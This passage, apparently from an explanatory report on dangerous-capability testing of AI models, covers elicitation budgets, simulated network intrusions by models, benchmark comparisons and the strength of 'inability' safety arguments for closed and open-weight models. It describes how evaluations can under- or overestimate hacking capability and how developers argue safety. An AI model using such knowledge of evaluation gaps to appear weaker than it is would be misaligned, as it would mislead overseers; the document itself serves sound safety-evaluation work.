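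Thorough elicitation is also expensive. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It recommends a token budget worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. For the 20 hours of expert work in "The Last Ones", at an assumed $100 an hour, that would be at least $4,000 per attempt. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so cost is a weak excuse for the largest companies, though it is a more serious obstacle for outside testers.

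Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's first two simulated networks, the attacker starts with access, faces no active defenders and is not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a network with stronger defences, but that network had no security team either.

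General benchmarks have a similar problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks. However, these scores come from one setup, so Astra might do better with a different scaffold or clearer instructions.

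This matters when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one already available. OpenAI made this kind of argument for gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful to an attacker, so the comparison needs to use tasks close to the actual threat.

Overestimating a model's capability in a test of this kind is less dangerous than underestimating it, but it can keep a useful model from people who defend networks or do medical research, and repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real warning. The best protection against both errors is to specify the type of attacker in advance and match the elicitation to that attacker's skill and budget. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", the argument that a model is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

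### How strong the argument is for different models

For a closed model, the argument that it lacks a dangerous capability can be strong when the model is far below the threshold. The argument is strongest when the model fails even easy versions of the dangerous task after testers with full access have fine-tuned it, and when the developer tests the final version and retests it regularly. If testers later discover a better method, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. But Goemans and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and anyone who steals the weights can use them as if they were public.

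The inability argument is much weaker for a closed model near the threshold, and the leading companies have already reached this point in some areas. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Clymer and colleagues had expected this in 2024, rating the inability argument as strong for weak models but poorly suited to very powerful ones. Once this argument fails, a developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent harm or that the model will not attempt it.

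For an open-weight model, the same test results support a weaker conclusion, because testers have to get as much out of the model as anyone who might ever modify it, and users can change it as soon as they download it. The results may still show that a model lacks a capability if it is very weak, or if it never learned the necessary knowledge and still lacks it after extensive fine-tuning. A developer could also argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that the release adds little to what people can already do with other models, but that does not show that the model lacks the capability.

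If the score is still rising at the budget limit, the tests do not show that either kind of model lacks the ability, only that, for example, it succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts when it can use at most 50 million tokens. That may be enough if no realistic attacker could afford more, but it becomes less reassuring as prices fall. A few failed attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain. METR's rule is to repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval is below the danger threshold, or else to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Testers could reasonably apply a similar rule to the token budget, raising it until the score levels off or until the budget exceeds what the attacker could afford, and otherwise assuming that the model has the ability.
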